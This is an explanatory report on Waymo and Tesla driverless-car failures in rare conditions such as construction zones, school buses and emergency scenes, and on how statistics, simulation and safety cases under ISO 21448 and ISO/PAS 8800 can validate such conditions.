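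Cones and closure signs are common, but their layout varies by site. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the filing for the June recall, attributes this to a failure to recognise the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures.

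On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo says the cars wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The second failure calls for better perception, but a car that recognises the closure and still swerves into it to avoid a merging lorry needs different priorities. Waymo's filing does not give the number of cars that failed in each way. A passenger quoted by The Washington Times (2026) said the car "started freaking out" near a merge. This would fit a conflict between hazards, but a passenger cannot know what the software detected.

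Waymo stopped freeway driving again on 19 May and later recalled 3,871 vehicles to update their software. The update was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and let remote assistants do more for a car that had entered a construction zone. It began resuming freeway service on 25 June, and all the affected cars had the new software by 29 June.

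The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers reports that Waymo's filing for the November recall lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that cars entered restricted construction zones three times in Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

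Another Waymo car tried to pass a rolling roadblock. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back while crews clear debris or a crash ahead. According to Rivers, the Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. It may have detected the police car as an object to drive around but not recognised that its weaving meant "stay behind me". Nobody outside Waymo can confirm this without the car's data.

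California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their repeated entries into construction zones an "imminent hazard". Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide on 18 November, but its cars kept driving on city streets. The next day it filed the recall, which covered 4,488 vehicles. It was still developing a remedy at the end of the month.

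The June filing lists 13 events in 38 days and the November filing lists 11 in 40 days, so the problem occurred almost as often after the remedy as before it. The remedy did not solve the problem for long, but it may still have had some effect, because Waymo may have driven many more freeway miles in the autumn and neither count is adjusted for mileage.

### Police hand signals and school buses

Some failures occurred after the car had stopped correctly. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* summarises Waymo's filing on a collision on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where officers were directing traffic by hand. The Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies is not a strong source, but The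 Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report, confirms that the officer was temporarily hidden.

The car had detected and obeyed the signal, but it apparently treated the instruction as over once the officer disappeared from view. No camera can see through a passing lorry, so the software has to keep the instruction in memory until the officer gives another one or has clearly left. If it keeps the instruction for too long, the car may block the intersection after the officer has gone. Waymo began to install an update in mid-September, four months after the collision, and finished on 6 November. AutoSpies does not explain how the update handles this tradeoff.

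The school-bus recall of December 2025 involved a similar error. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that were stopped or stopping for a school bus with flashing red lights, then drove on before the lights went off or the stop arm retracted. According to the company's explanation, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the cars were designed not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. The software could classify a waiting car as blocking the bus and move it out of the way. The rule against obstructing the bus had overridden the rule that protects children crossing the road. Waymo said that the sensors for detecting people remained fully functional and that it knew of no collisions.

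Waymo finished that update on 17 November 2025, but it did not eliminate the violations. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the update had failed, and The Straits Times reports that most of the violations came after it. This is weaker evidence of failure than it seems, because the faulty software had been on the road for about three months before the update, while about a year passed between the update and NHTSA's new inquiry. If the update had halved the monthly rate of violations, two thirds of them would still have come afterwards, even if the fleet had not grown.

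### A power cut and emergency scenes

In the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, some Waymo cars judged the dark traffic lights correctly but waited for remote assistants to confirm their judgment. The bad response therefore came from the operator's system as a whole rather than from perception. Waymo's remedy reduces the number of these requests, which helps cars drive through a power cut rather than avoid one, but no comparable power cut is known to have tested it.

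Failures around police and fire crews led NHTSA to demand action from the whole industry in July 2026. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, driverless cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to recognise or respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones. The list covers all three kinds of failure, including perception problems, such as not detecting a flare, and response problems, such as stopping correctly for a fire engine but blocking its path.

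In the letter, NHTSA calls this inability a "functional insufficiency", safety engineers' term for a design limit, and denies that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". Companies therefore cannot easily excuse such failures as freak events. The agency told developers to focus on the problem and planned to hear their solutions by the end of the month.

The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* says the letter does not name a company but its details suggest Waymo. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) identifies Waymo as the target. Waymo runs the largest robotaxi fleet in the United States, so it would probably have the most such incidents even if its cars were no worse than anyone else's. The June software for construction zones also improved how the cars respond to emergency vehicles there, but that addresses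 only part of NHTSA's complaint.

Assisted cars have also driven into emergency scenes. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that the driver said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, and the driver had a reason to blame the car. If his account is true, the car's perception or planning failed, and its driver-monitoring camera also failed to detect that he was asleep.

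### Repairs and restrictions

A remedy can either add the ability the cars lacked or keep them away from the conditions that require it. Waymo has often restricted its cars first and fixed the problem later.

| Case | Main failure | Repair | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla in glare, fog and dust | Did not detect the hazard or the poor visibility in time | Updates with no published test of their effect | None in NHTSA's notices |
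| Waymo in floods | Responded badly | Still under development when Waymo filed the recall | Avoids faster roads when flood risk is high |
| Waymo in closed lanes, spring | Did not recognise closures, or misjudged priorities | New software in June | No freeway driving from 19 May to 25 June |
| Waymo in closed lanes, autumn | Unclear | Under development | No freeway driving |
| Waymo and the hidden officer | Misjudged | New software by November | None reported |
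| Waymo and school buses | Misjudged | New software, but violations continued | None reported |
| Waymo in the power cut | Responded badly | More context and fewer requests for help | None lasting |

A restriction can work within hours, while the alternative takes months. It is also easier to verify. If no Waymo car drives on a freeway, none will enter a closed freeway lane, regardless of the software. But the restriction does not make the car any better at handling closed lanes, and passengers lose part of the service. Under the definition of resilience used earlier, the fleet has reduced its function safely but has not yet recovered.

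Restrictions also work only when the operator knows about a problem in advance. It can use a weather forecast to keep cars off roads that may flood, and a list of planned works to avoid closed ramps, but it can't predict where a police officer will step into a junction to direct traffic. Avoiding every improvised police signal would mean taking the cars off the road entirely, so the cars have to get better at handling these signals.

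Who controls the cars also affects how a company can respond. Waymo owns its fleet and could apply its flood restriction to every affected car on the day of the incident. Tesla's cars belong to their drivers, who decide when to turn FSD on. Tesla could disable FSD remotely or have it switch off in glare and fog, but an automatic switch-off would depend on the same monitor that NHTSA suspects of missing those conditions.

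Outsiders cannot easily judge whether a repair worked, because Waymo's filings describe what each update should do but include no test results. The best public evidence of success is that no new failures occur after the cars return to the same conditions. By that standard, the closed-lane and school-bus repairs fell short, and the hand-signal repair is too recent to judge.

Some of Waymo's earlier recalls concerned more clearly defined problems. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) mentions one over poles and similar permanent objects, and the one over the towed pickup. Such problems may be easier to fix because a pole looks much the same everywhere, whereas each construction site combines cones, signs, workers and traffic differently. Failures involving poles may also have recurred without attracting attention.

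### What the case records leave out

These cases are not a representative sample, so counting published incidents can't show which company's perception is better. A robotaxi that enters a closed lane makes the news if a passenger films it, but the same mistake may go unreported if the car is empty at night. Waymo cars are also easy to recognise, whereas a private Tesla that makes the same mistake looks like any badly driven car unless its driver mentions FSD or the company reports the crash.

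Companies may also fail to report what they should. Cruise's first report to NHTSA about the 2023 crash did not mention that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting during part of the period it is investigating, so the true count may be higher than nine.

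Even reported crashes can reveal little, because companies may have details removed from the public version. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identifies three further deaths in redacted federal records. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes another fatal crash for which Tesla reported that driver assistance was engaged but redacted the data. Without the details, an outsider cannot tell whether glare, a rare object or something ordinary was involved.

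For its visibility investigation, NHTSA counts a crash if FSD was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds before impact, so FSD was not necessarily at fault in every crash counted. A car at 100 km/h travels more than 400 metres in that time, and the driver may have taken over long before the crash. The wide window is still sensible, because FSD might disengage a second before impact, and a narrow window could then exclude a crash it had caused.

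Another gap in the public record is the role of the people who assist driverless cars remotely. After his own investigation, US Senator Markey (2026) wrote to NHTSA that the industry was "deeply opaque" about its reliance on remote operators. When a robotaxi passes a school bus, the public record may not show whether the software made the decision or a remote operator told the car to proceed, as happened in at least one case. Retraining the perception network would not prevent a remote operator's error.

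The most serious gap is exposure, the distance the cars drove in these conditions. If Teslas with FSD engaged had driven 10 million miles in glare, fog and dust, nine crashes would be one every 1.1 million miles, which would be alarming. If they had driven a billion miles, the rate would be one every 111 million, which might be better than that of human drivers. Waymo's overall crash rates are lower than those of human drivers, but they cover mostly ordinary driving and so do not establish how safe its cars are in rare conditions.

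NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage from July 2024 onward, divided by driving mode and car model but not by visibility, so even a complete answer would not give the crash rate in fog. It would also leave out the miles driven around the time of the fatal crash in November 2023.

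## Can test miles and simulation show that rare conditions are handled?

Test miles can show that a car seldom crashes in ordinary driving. But so few of those miles include any given rare condition that even a perfect record in it proves little. Simulation can produce as many foggy drives as needed, but the results apply to real roads only if simulated fog affects perception the way real fog does.

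### The rule of three

Suppose a car fails p times per mile on average, and each mile is independent of the others. The probability that it drives n miles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so p = −ln(0.05)/n = 2.996/n ≈ 3/n

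If a car's true failure rate were higher than 3/n per mile, it would complete n miles without a failure less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and the shortcut the "rule of three". After 3,000 miles without a failure, for example, the bound is one failure per 1,000 miles. The true rate may be much lower, but 3,000 miles is too few to establish that.

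*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this reasoning to road deaths. The US rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) gives a 2025 rate of 1.10, which makes the distance 272 million miles.

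The required distance is shortest when the test records no deaths. If the testers decide beforehand to allow one death, it rises to about 430 million miles. Showing that a car is better than human drivers takes many more miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the car's true death rate is 20% lower than theirs, a test needs 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. If the rate is only 5% lower, the test needs 215 billion.

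By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the first calculation, but its record includes a death. *Data*, a news article about Waymo's crashes in Phoenix, describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell, and was hit by another car. The Waymo car may not have been at fault, but the national rate counts deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one. Waymo writes that it has not yet driven enough miles to draw conclusions about deaths.

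### One mile in 10,000

Suppose one mile in 10,000 is driven in dense fog. Then 270 million miles of driving include only 27,000 miles in dense fog. If the cars had no crashes in those miles, the upper bound on their crash rate in fog is 3/27,000, or one crash per 9,000 miles. The table shows how quickly the amount of evidence falls as conditions become rarer.

| Share of all driving | Miles in 270 million | Upper bound after no failures |
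|---|---|---|
| All of it | 270 million | 1 per 90 million miles |
| 1 mile in 100 | 2.7 million | 1 per 900,000 miles |
| 1 mile in 10,000 | 27,000 | 1 per 9,000 miles |
| 1 mile in 1 million | 270 | 1 per 90 miles |

In the places where Waymo operates, the average human driver has a crash with an injury about once every 265,000 miles. A perfect record in the fog would therefore be compatible with a crash rate almost 30 times as high. Bringing the bound down to the human average would take about 800,000 miles of fog, and so 8 billion miles in total. A fleet driving two million miles a week would need 77 years. (People also crash more often in fog, so the right comparison would be somewhat easier to meet, but public mileage data rarely show how far people drive in such conditions.)

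Even these bounds are optimistic because foggy miles are not independent. All 27,000 could come from 40 foggy mornings, with hundreds of cars passing through the same fog banks. If failures depend mostly on the type of fog, the effective sample size is closer to 40 than to 27,000. Software updates add another problem, because a failure-free mile driven with last year's version is evidence for this year's only if the new version is at least as good in fog, which is part of what the test is supposed to establish. An operator that withdraws its cars when the forecast is bad, as Waymo has done for floods, also collects mostly the milder cases.

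Counting encounters instead of miles makes some of these tests practical. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that California's ban will stay in place until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. If its cars pass 3,000 lane closures without trying to enter one, the upper bound on the rate is one entry per 1,000 closures. A large fleet could collect that many encounters fairly soon. That result might not be good enough, since a fleet that passes 500 closures a day might still enter one every two days.

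### What Waymo's crash record establishes

Waymo compares its driverless miles with a benchmark for human drivers. The rates below are per million miles.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Crash in which any vehicle's airbag deploys | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

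Waymo's researchers build the benchmark from police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates. They include crashes regardless of who was at fault but leave out freeways. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because two human drivers who hit each other both belong to the benchmark population, whereas a crash between a Waymo car and a human driver usually involves only one Waymo car. Counting crashes would therefore make the human rate look too low.

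They also raise the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. This is the most debatable step, but without it the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes. The airbag comparison doesn't use this correction.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes its independent study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers reviewed crash reports and kept only those that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The difference in reportable crashes was smaller in San Francisco, at 35%. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.

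Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, reports that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Slower streets probably explain some of the difference in severity. Jacobs also notes that a larger share of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark. This might reflect a weakness in perception, or only that people hail more robotaxis at night. Distinguishing between these explanations would require crash rates rather than shares of crashes, and the mileage needed to calculate them is missing here too.

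Together, these findings are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average drivers would on the same city streets. That average includes drunk and tired drivers, so the comparison doesn't show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver. The comparison also doesn't adjust for time of day, and it covers only cities that get almost no snow.

The incidents in closed freeway lanes could not have affected the 82% figure, because the comparison excludes freeways and nobody was hurt in them. According to *Data*, the federal crash data contained no Phoenix incident related to freeway construction, although Waymo cars there had driven past ramp-closure signs in April 2026. A crash database can therefore contain no failures in a condition that the cars repeatedly mishandle.

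An average can also hide a condition that does cause crashes. Suppose that in one mile out of 10,000, Waymo's cars were 100 times as likely to have an injury crash as the average human driver. Over 271 million miles, those miles would account for about 10 of the roughly 180 injury crashes. Removing them would improve the overall reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers only from 82% to 83%.

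### Getting more from fewer miles

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews ten ways to reduce the test distance that follows from ISO 21448, the standard on design limits. The standard's formula, a general form of the rule of three, gives the distance as −ln(α)/A, where A is the acceptable rate of harm and α is the accepted risk that a system with a rate of exactly A passes by luck.

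The easiest way to shorten the test is to require less confidence in the result, which makes it more likely that a car passes by luck. The distance is 3/A at 95% confidence, but only about 1.1/A at the 67% used in the standard's example. The shorter test doesn't make the car any safer, and Betschinske and colleagues warn that outsiders could see an unjustified reduction in confidence as negligence.

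A better way is to split the risk into parts and measure each where it is easiest to measure. Suppose the safety target is that a car misses a stopped truck in low sun at most once per 100 million miles. Demonstrating this directly with 95% confidence would take about 300 million miles without a miss. Traffic data might show, with 97.5% confidence, that a car meets such a truck at most once per 100,000 miles. To meet the target, the car could then miss at most one in 1,000 of these trucks. About 3,700 staged encounters without a miss would demonstrate that with 97.5% confidence, giving a combined confidence of at least 95%. However, the staged encounters have to vary as real ones do. Repeating the test with the same clean white truck on the same track would provide little evidence about other trucks and roads.

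Near misses can also provide evidence, and they are much more common than crashes. Extreme value analysis fits a curve to the closest calls and extrapolates to collisions. In the research that Betschinske and colleagues cite, this method needed far less driving than counting crashes, though the results depended heavily on how the researchers measured closeness. It probably works better for cars that follow too closely than for cars that fail to detect objects, because a car that fails to detect a truck may not have had a series of gradually worsening near misses beforehand.

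#### Scenario-based testing

In scenario-based testing, engineers choose the situations that matter and test them instead of waiting for them to occur on the road. They start with a description in words, such as a van changing lanes to reveal a stopped truck in low sun. They then give each quantity a range, for example a speed of 80 to 130 km/h, a gap of 40 to 120 metres and a sun 2 to 15 degrees above the horizon. Finally, they pick specific values and run the test on a track or in a simulator. To estimate the overall risk, they multiply the number of times each scenario occurs per hour of driving by the probability that the car fails in it, and add up the results.

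The number of tests grows quickly with each quantity varied, and ten values for each of eight quantities already make 100 million combinations. Engineers therefore test a coarse grid and assume that the car behaves smoothly between the points. Betschinske and colleagues cite research showing that this assumption doesn't hold in general, and it seems particularly doubtful for neural networks, whose output can change sharply after a tiny change in the image. They also found no agreed threshold for how much of the range of scenarios the tests must cover.

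#### Importance sampling

Importance sampling tests rare conditions far more often than they occur, then corrects the estimated failure rate for this oversampling. Suppose one drive in 10,000 takes place in dense fog, and the car fails in 2% of those drives and never otherwise. The true failure rate is then two per million drives. If engineers simulate 10,000 randomly chosen drives, about one will be foggy, and they will have a 98% chance of seeing no failure at all.

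Instead, they simulate 5,000 foggy drives and 5,000 clear ones, and see about 100 failures. Fog makes up half of the sample instead of one drive in 10,000, so each failure in fog gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.0002/10,000, or two per million drives, which is correct. Random sampling would have needed about 50 million drives to produce 100 failures.

The method depends on knowing how common fog is. If fog is three times as common as the engineers assumed, the true rate is three times their estimate. The engineers also have to be right about which conditions are dangerous. Clear drives have a weight of about 2, so one failure in a clear drive would raise the estimate from 2 to 202 per million. If clear weather contains a rare danger that does not show up in 5,000 drives, the estimate will look precise but be far too low. Researchers use importance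 sampling in simulation, but Betschinske and colleagues found nobody who had applied it to test drives on real roads.

#### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference combines test results with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what an assessor believed before the test. The choice of prior strongly affects the result when failures are rare. A flat prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, gives the usual 3/n after n clean miles. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives 1.92/n, which shortens the required test by about a third without any additional evidence. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted way to include expert knowledge.

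The conservative version asks less of the assessor. Suppose the limit is B failures per mile. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the car's true rate is at or below some better value ε, and the calculation then uses the least favourable prior that fits this statement. That prior puts all the confidence exactly at ε and all the doubt just above B. After n clean miles, the probability that the car meets the limit is at least

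θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−Bn))

If the assessor is 90% confident before testing that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the US average, reaching 95% confidence that it is no worse than average takes about 75 million miles without a death, instead of 272 million. If the assessor is 50% confident before testing, it takes 297 million. Most of the reduction comes from the assessor's prior confidence, which therefore has to be justified with other evidence.

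Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, accept that cars need a basis for confidence beyond test driving before mass deployment, since it is impractical to do enough test driving to rely on that alone. Such a basis is hard to find for rare conditions. An assessor with good reason to be 90% confident in a car's overall record may have no good reason to be as confident in its behaviour in fog. Waymo was presumably confident in its June 2026 update for closed lanes, but by early November its cars were entering closed lanes again.

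### Simulating rare scenes

Sensor data recorded on real drives is the most realistic material for a simulation. Engineers can feed it into new software and compare the output with the old version's. But the recording doesn't change when the new software steers differently, and Betschinske and colleagues note that a new camera, or even a new mounting position, can make old recordings unrepresentative.

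Crash reconstructions also let the simulated car act. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the mistakes people make, but it can't reveal mistakes that the software might make and people rarely do, such as driving between cones into a construction zone because the software gives priority to another hazard.

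A *sensor simulator* creates scenes that nobody has recorded by calculating what each sensor would measure. For a camera, it traces light from the sun to the lens and adds flare and saturated pixels. For lidar, it calculates how much of each pulse comes back. Small errors can matter. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, a pulse reflected from a truck 80 metres away returns with about 0.8% of the strength it would have in clear air. If the simulated fog is 20% too dense, that falls to 0.3%, and the simulated lidar may miss a truck that a real one would detect. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that models of sensors, surroundings and vehicles are not yet accurate enough to replace road tests completely.

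A *perception error model* introduces errors directly into the simulator's correct list of objects, for example by deleting a truck or reporting it a second late. Because it doesn't use sensor data, it is fast enough for millions of runs. Popov and colleagues use a more abstract version. Their simulated car moves at random between eight states, defined by whether it is at an intersection, whether it is driving faster than 15 m/s and whether a hazard requires it to brake. The car detects each hazard in time, late or not at all, and some hazards end in an accident.

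With such a model, engineers can see how much each component contributes to the risk. But its accuracy depends on the rates they put in, and these are hard to estimate for rare events. Popov and colleagues took their rates from recordings of human driving. One transition, in which a car driving fast through an intersection has to brake, occurred only twice in the data. They derived a rate of 1,800 per hour from those two cases, which are compatible with anything from roughly 200 to 5,000. The simulated errors also have to persist from frame to frame, because real networks can miss an object in several consecutive frames.

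*Generative world models* are neural networks that learn from driving videos to produce the images a car would record next, given how it steers and brakes. An engineer can request a flooded street in words or turn a recorded summer drive into a snowy one, which makes unusual scenes much easier to create. The network learns what floods look like, but it may not learn how deep water reflects a laser pulse or affects a car. Floods are also rare in its training videos, so it may be least accurate in the scenes engineers most need it for. It also can't supply the frequencies that importance sampling requires, because how often it generates a flood depends on its training data and instructions.

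### Checking whether a simulator is credible

The basic way to check a simulator is to stage a scene on a track, rebuild it in the simulator, and compare how perception performs in each. The detector should recognise a truck at the same distance in both, with similar confidence, and lose it at the same moments. Realistic images alone are not enough. The comparison is more convincing if engineers record the simulator's prediction before they run the track test, since they can otherwise adjust the simulated fog until the results match.

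A simulator can match the number of perception failures on the track without reproducing the same failures. Suppose perception fails in 10 of 100 scenes on the track and in 10 of their 100 simulated copies. The simulator probably reproduces the cause if the same ten scenes fail in both, but if ten different scenes fail, the equal totals are a coincidence, and improving the software in the simulator may not improve its performance on the road.

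The rule of three also limits these checks. Suppose a simulator predicts that a car misses one truck in 10,000 in heavy spray. If engineers stage 300 real encounters and the car misses none, they have shown only that the miss rate is probably below one in 100. Confirming the prediction would take about 30,000 encounters, the work the simulator was meant to save. Engineers can check common results, such as the distance at which perception first detects the truck, but they have to trust the simulator about the rare ones. That trust is reasonable for fog slightly denser than they tested, but much less so for a combination of spray, low sun and a dirty lens that they never staged.

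### Situations nobody thought of

A simulator with hand-written scenarios contains only what its makers put into it. A police car that weaves across a freeway to hold back traffic will appear only if somebody knows about the practice and thinks to add it. Random variation doesn't help much, because it can change the speed of the police car or the colour of the sky, but it won't add a scenario in which weaving is a signal to stay back.

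Generative models weaken this objection because they can combine things in ways that nobody listed. They still draw on their training videos, so a model trained before e-scooters existed would probably not have produced one. Somebody also has to recognise the failure. If the simulated car passes the weaving police car without touching anything, an automatic collision check will record a success.

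New situations therefore have to come from the road, and Betschinske and colleagues conclude that none of the ten approaches can fully replace road driving. But new situations turn up slowly on the road if there are as many rare kinds as the heavy-tail argument requires.

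## How does a safety case deal with conditions nobody has tested?

New situations turn up slowly on the road, so developers have to decide whether to release a car without having tested it in many rare conditions. A safety case justifies that decision with a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is acceptably safe for a stated use. Developers can exclude an untested condition from the operational design domain (ODD), show that a general safeguard works whatever the condition, or openly accept the remaining risk and watch for signs that they misjudged it.

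### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement that can turn out to be false, such as "the car stops in time for a stopped truck when glare blinds its cameras". Evidence includes test results, analyses and records from the road. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A track test with one white truck, for example, supports a claim about trucks in general only if there is reason to think other trucks reflect laser pulses about as well. Smaller claims support larger ones, so the case forms a tree with evidence at the bottom.

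A defeater is a specific reason to doubt part of the safety case. It may contradict a claim (a car hit a truck in glare), discredit the evidence (the testers cleaned the lidar before every run), or show that the evidence doesn't establish the claim (the tests were sound, but all took place in summer). Untested conditions usually raise the third kind of doubt. Developers can respond by adding new evidence, narrowing the claim, or recording the doubt as a remaining risk.

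UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) ties a safety case to a particular application in a specified environment. A safety case for robotaxis in Phoenix therefore doesn't cover the same cars in Boston.

### A fragment of the case for glare

Suppose a robotaxi with cameras, lidar and radar is driving on a motorway at 100 km/h when low sun blinds its forward cameras. A runtime monitor should detect the glare, and the car should then slow to 80 km/h and rely on lidar. The developers claim that in such glare the car hits a stopped vehicle at most three times per billion kilometres of driving. The figures in this example are invented.

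| Supporting claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The car seldom meets a stopped vehicle in blinding glare | Field data | Glare once per 1,000 km, with a stopped vehicle in the lane in one episode out of 10,000 |
| The monitor raises the alarm in time | Recorded drives into low sun | Within 1 second in 99% of episodes |
| The car slows down promptly | Track tests | From 100 to 80 km/h in 2.8 seconds |
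| Lidar alone detects the vehicle | Staged encounters | 999 out of 1,000 detected by 70 m |
| The car can stop within that distance | Braking tests | 61 m from 80 km/h, braking at 5 m/s² |

On these figures, the car has 100 such encounters per billion kilometres. From 100 km/h it needs 91 metres to stop, so it is too fast for lidar's 70 metres until the monitor has raised the alarm and the speed has dropped to about 87 km/h. This takes about three seconds. If an episode of glare lasts five minutes, 1% of the encounters fall within those three seconds. The monitor fails in another 1%, and lidar misses the vehicle in 0.1%. The expected number of collisions is 100 × (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.001), or 2.1 per billion kilometres, which is within the limit. (This counts every encounter at too high a speed as a collision, although harder braking on a dry road would prevent many of them.)

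Lidar misses contribute least to the total, but lidar recall is the weakest part of the case because its evidence is the least likely to represent real driving. Low sun often follows rain, and lorries on the wet road throw up spray that scatters laser pulses. Suppose nobody has tested glare and spray together, a third of the glare episodes involve spray, and lidar detects only 95% of stopped vehicles in those episodes. The expected number of collisions is then 3.7, above the limit. Errors in the alarm times would show up much sooner than errors in lidar recall, because the fleet drives into low sun every day but rarely meets a stopped vehicle there.

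The developers could stage encounters in sun and spray, or keep the cars off wet motorways when the sun is low. They could also replace the fixed 80 km/h with a rule that the car must always be able to stop within its sensors' current range. At 60 km/h, for example, it needs only 36 metres to stop. The rule would cover smoke, dust and causes of reduced range that nobody listed. It works only if the car can measure its sensors' range in those conditions, so the developers would need evidence that it can.

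### When results carry over to another condition

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested whether a lidar detector that meets a target in one condition also meets it in another. The detector combined four networks and rejected any detection whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold. The target was a limit on the average share of wrong detections among those the detector accepted. They set the threshold in one condition, such as clear weather, and used it unchanged in another, such as rain.

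With a limit of 10%, one threshold kept wrong detections to about 9% in clear weather but let through 17% in rain. AUROC rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856, so it did not reveal the increase. With a limit of 1%, some thresholds did carry over, but they rejected at least 71% of the correct detections. Each of these is a real car missing from the planner's input, so Patel and Jung want a second target for missed objects.

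These results treat each frame as independent, which overstates the evidence. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, neither of their two public datasets was large enough to show that the detector met the 1% limit. For each condition, that would take at least 299 recordings without a wrong detection to choose the threshold and 368 more to test it. The larger validation set had 150. By the same formula, showing that lidar misses at most one stopped vehicle in 1,000 would take 2,995 independent encounters without a miss in sun and spray alone. Until developers have such data, Patel and Jung would treat the condition as unverified.

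A single limit for every situation can also be too strict. *When and How Severely* (2026) reports that one overall limit on sensor noise was too strict for four of six driving scenarios. It proposes a separate limit for each scenario. It also proposes limiting how often severe errors occur, because two kinds of noise can cause the same average error but different numbers of severe errors.

### What the standards contribute

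ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), provides the general framework for arguing about design limits. In the glare fragment, developers would use the standard to identify low sun as a triggering condition, set the limit of three collisions and decide how to test it. Patel and Jung note that the standard's worked statistical argument assumes a single environment, so the argument does not settle whether results from dry roads count as evidence for driving in spray. The 2022 edition is still current, but ISS, Serbia's standards institute, lists a revision that reached the working-draft stage in July 2026.

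ISO/PAS 8800, or ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers the machine-learned parts of the car. It adds claims about requirements, training data, testing and monitoring, for example that the lidar network was trained on enough examples of stopped vehicles. If an AI system meets its requirements for only some inputs, its developers have to identify this and report it to the team responsible for the larger system. iTeh's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) notes that the document does not go into the details of deep neural networks, which perception mostly uses. Nolte and colleagues add that it presupposes a safety analysis of the whole vehicle and does not explain how to connect that analysis to measures such as recall. The document is due for revision, according to ISS's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024).

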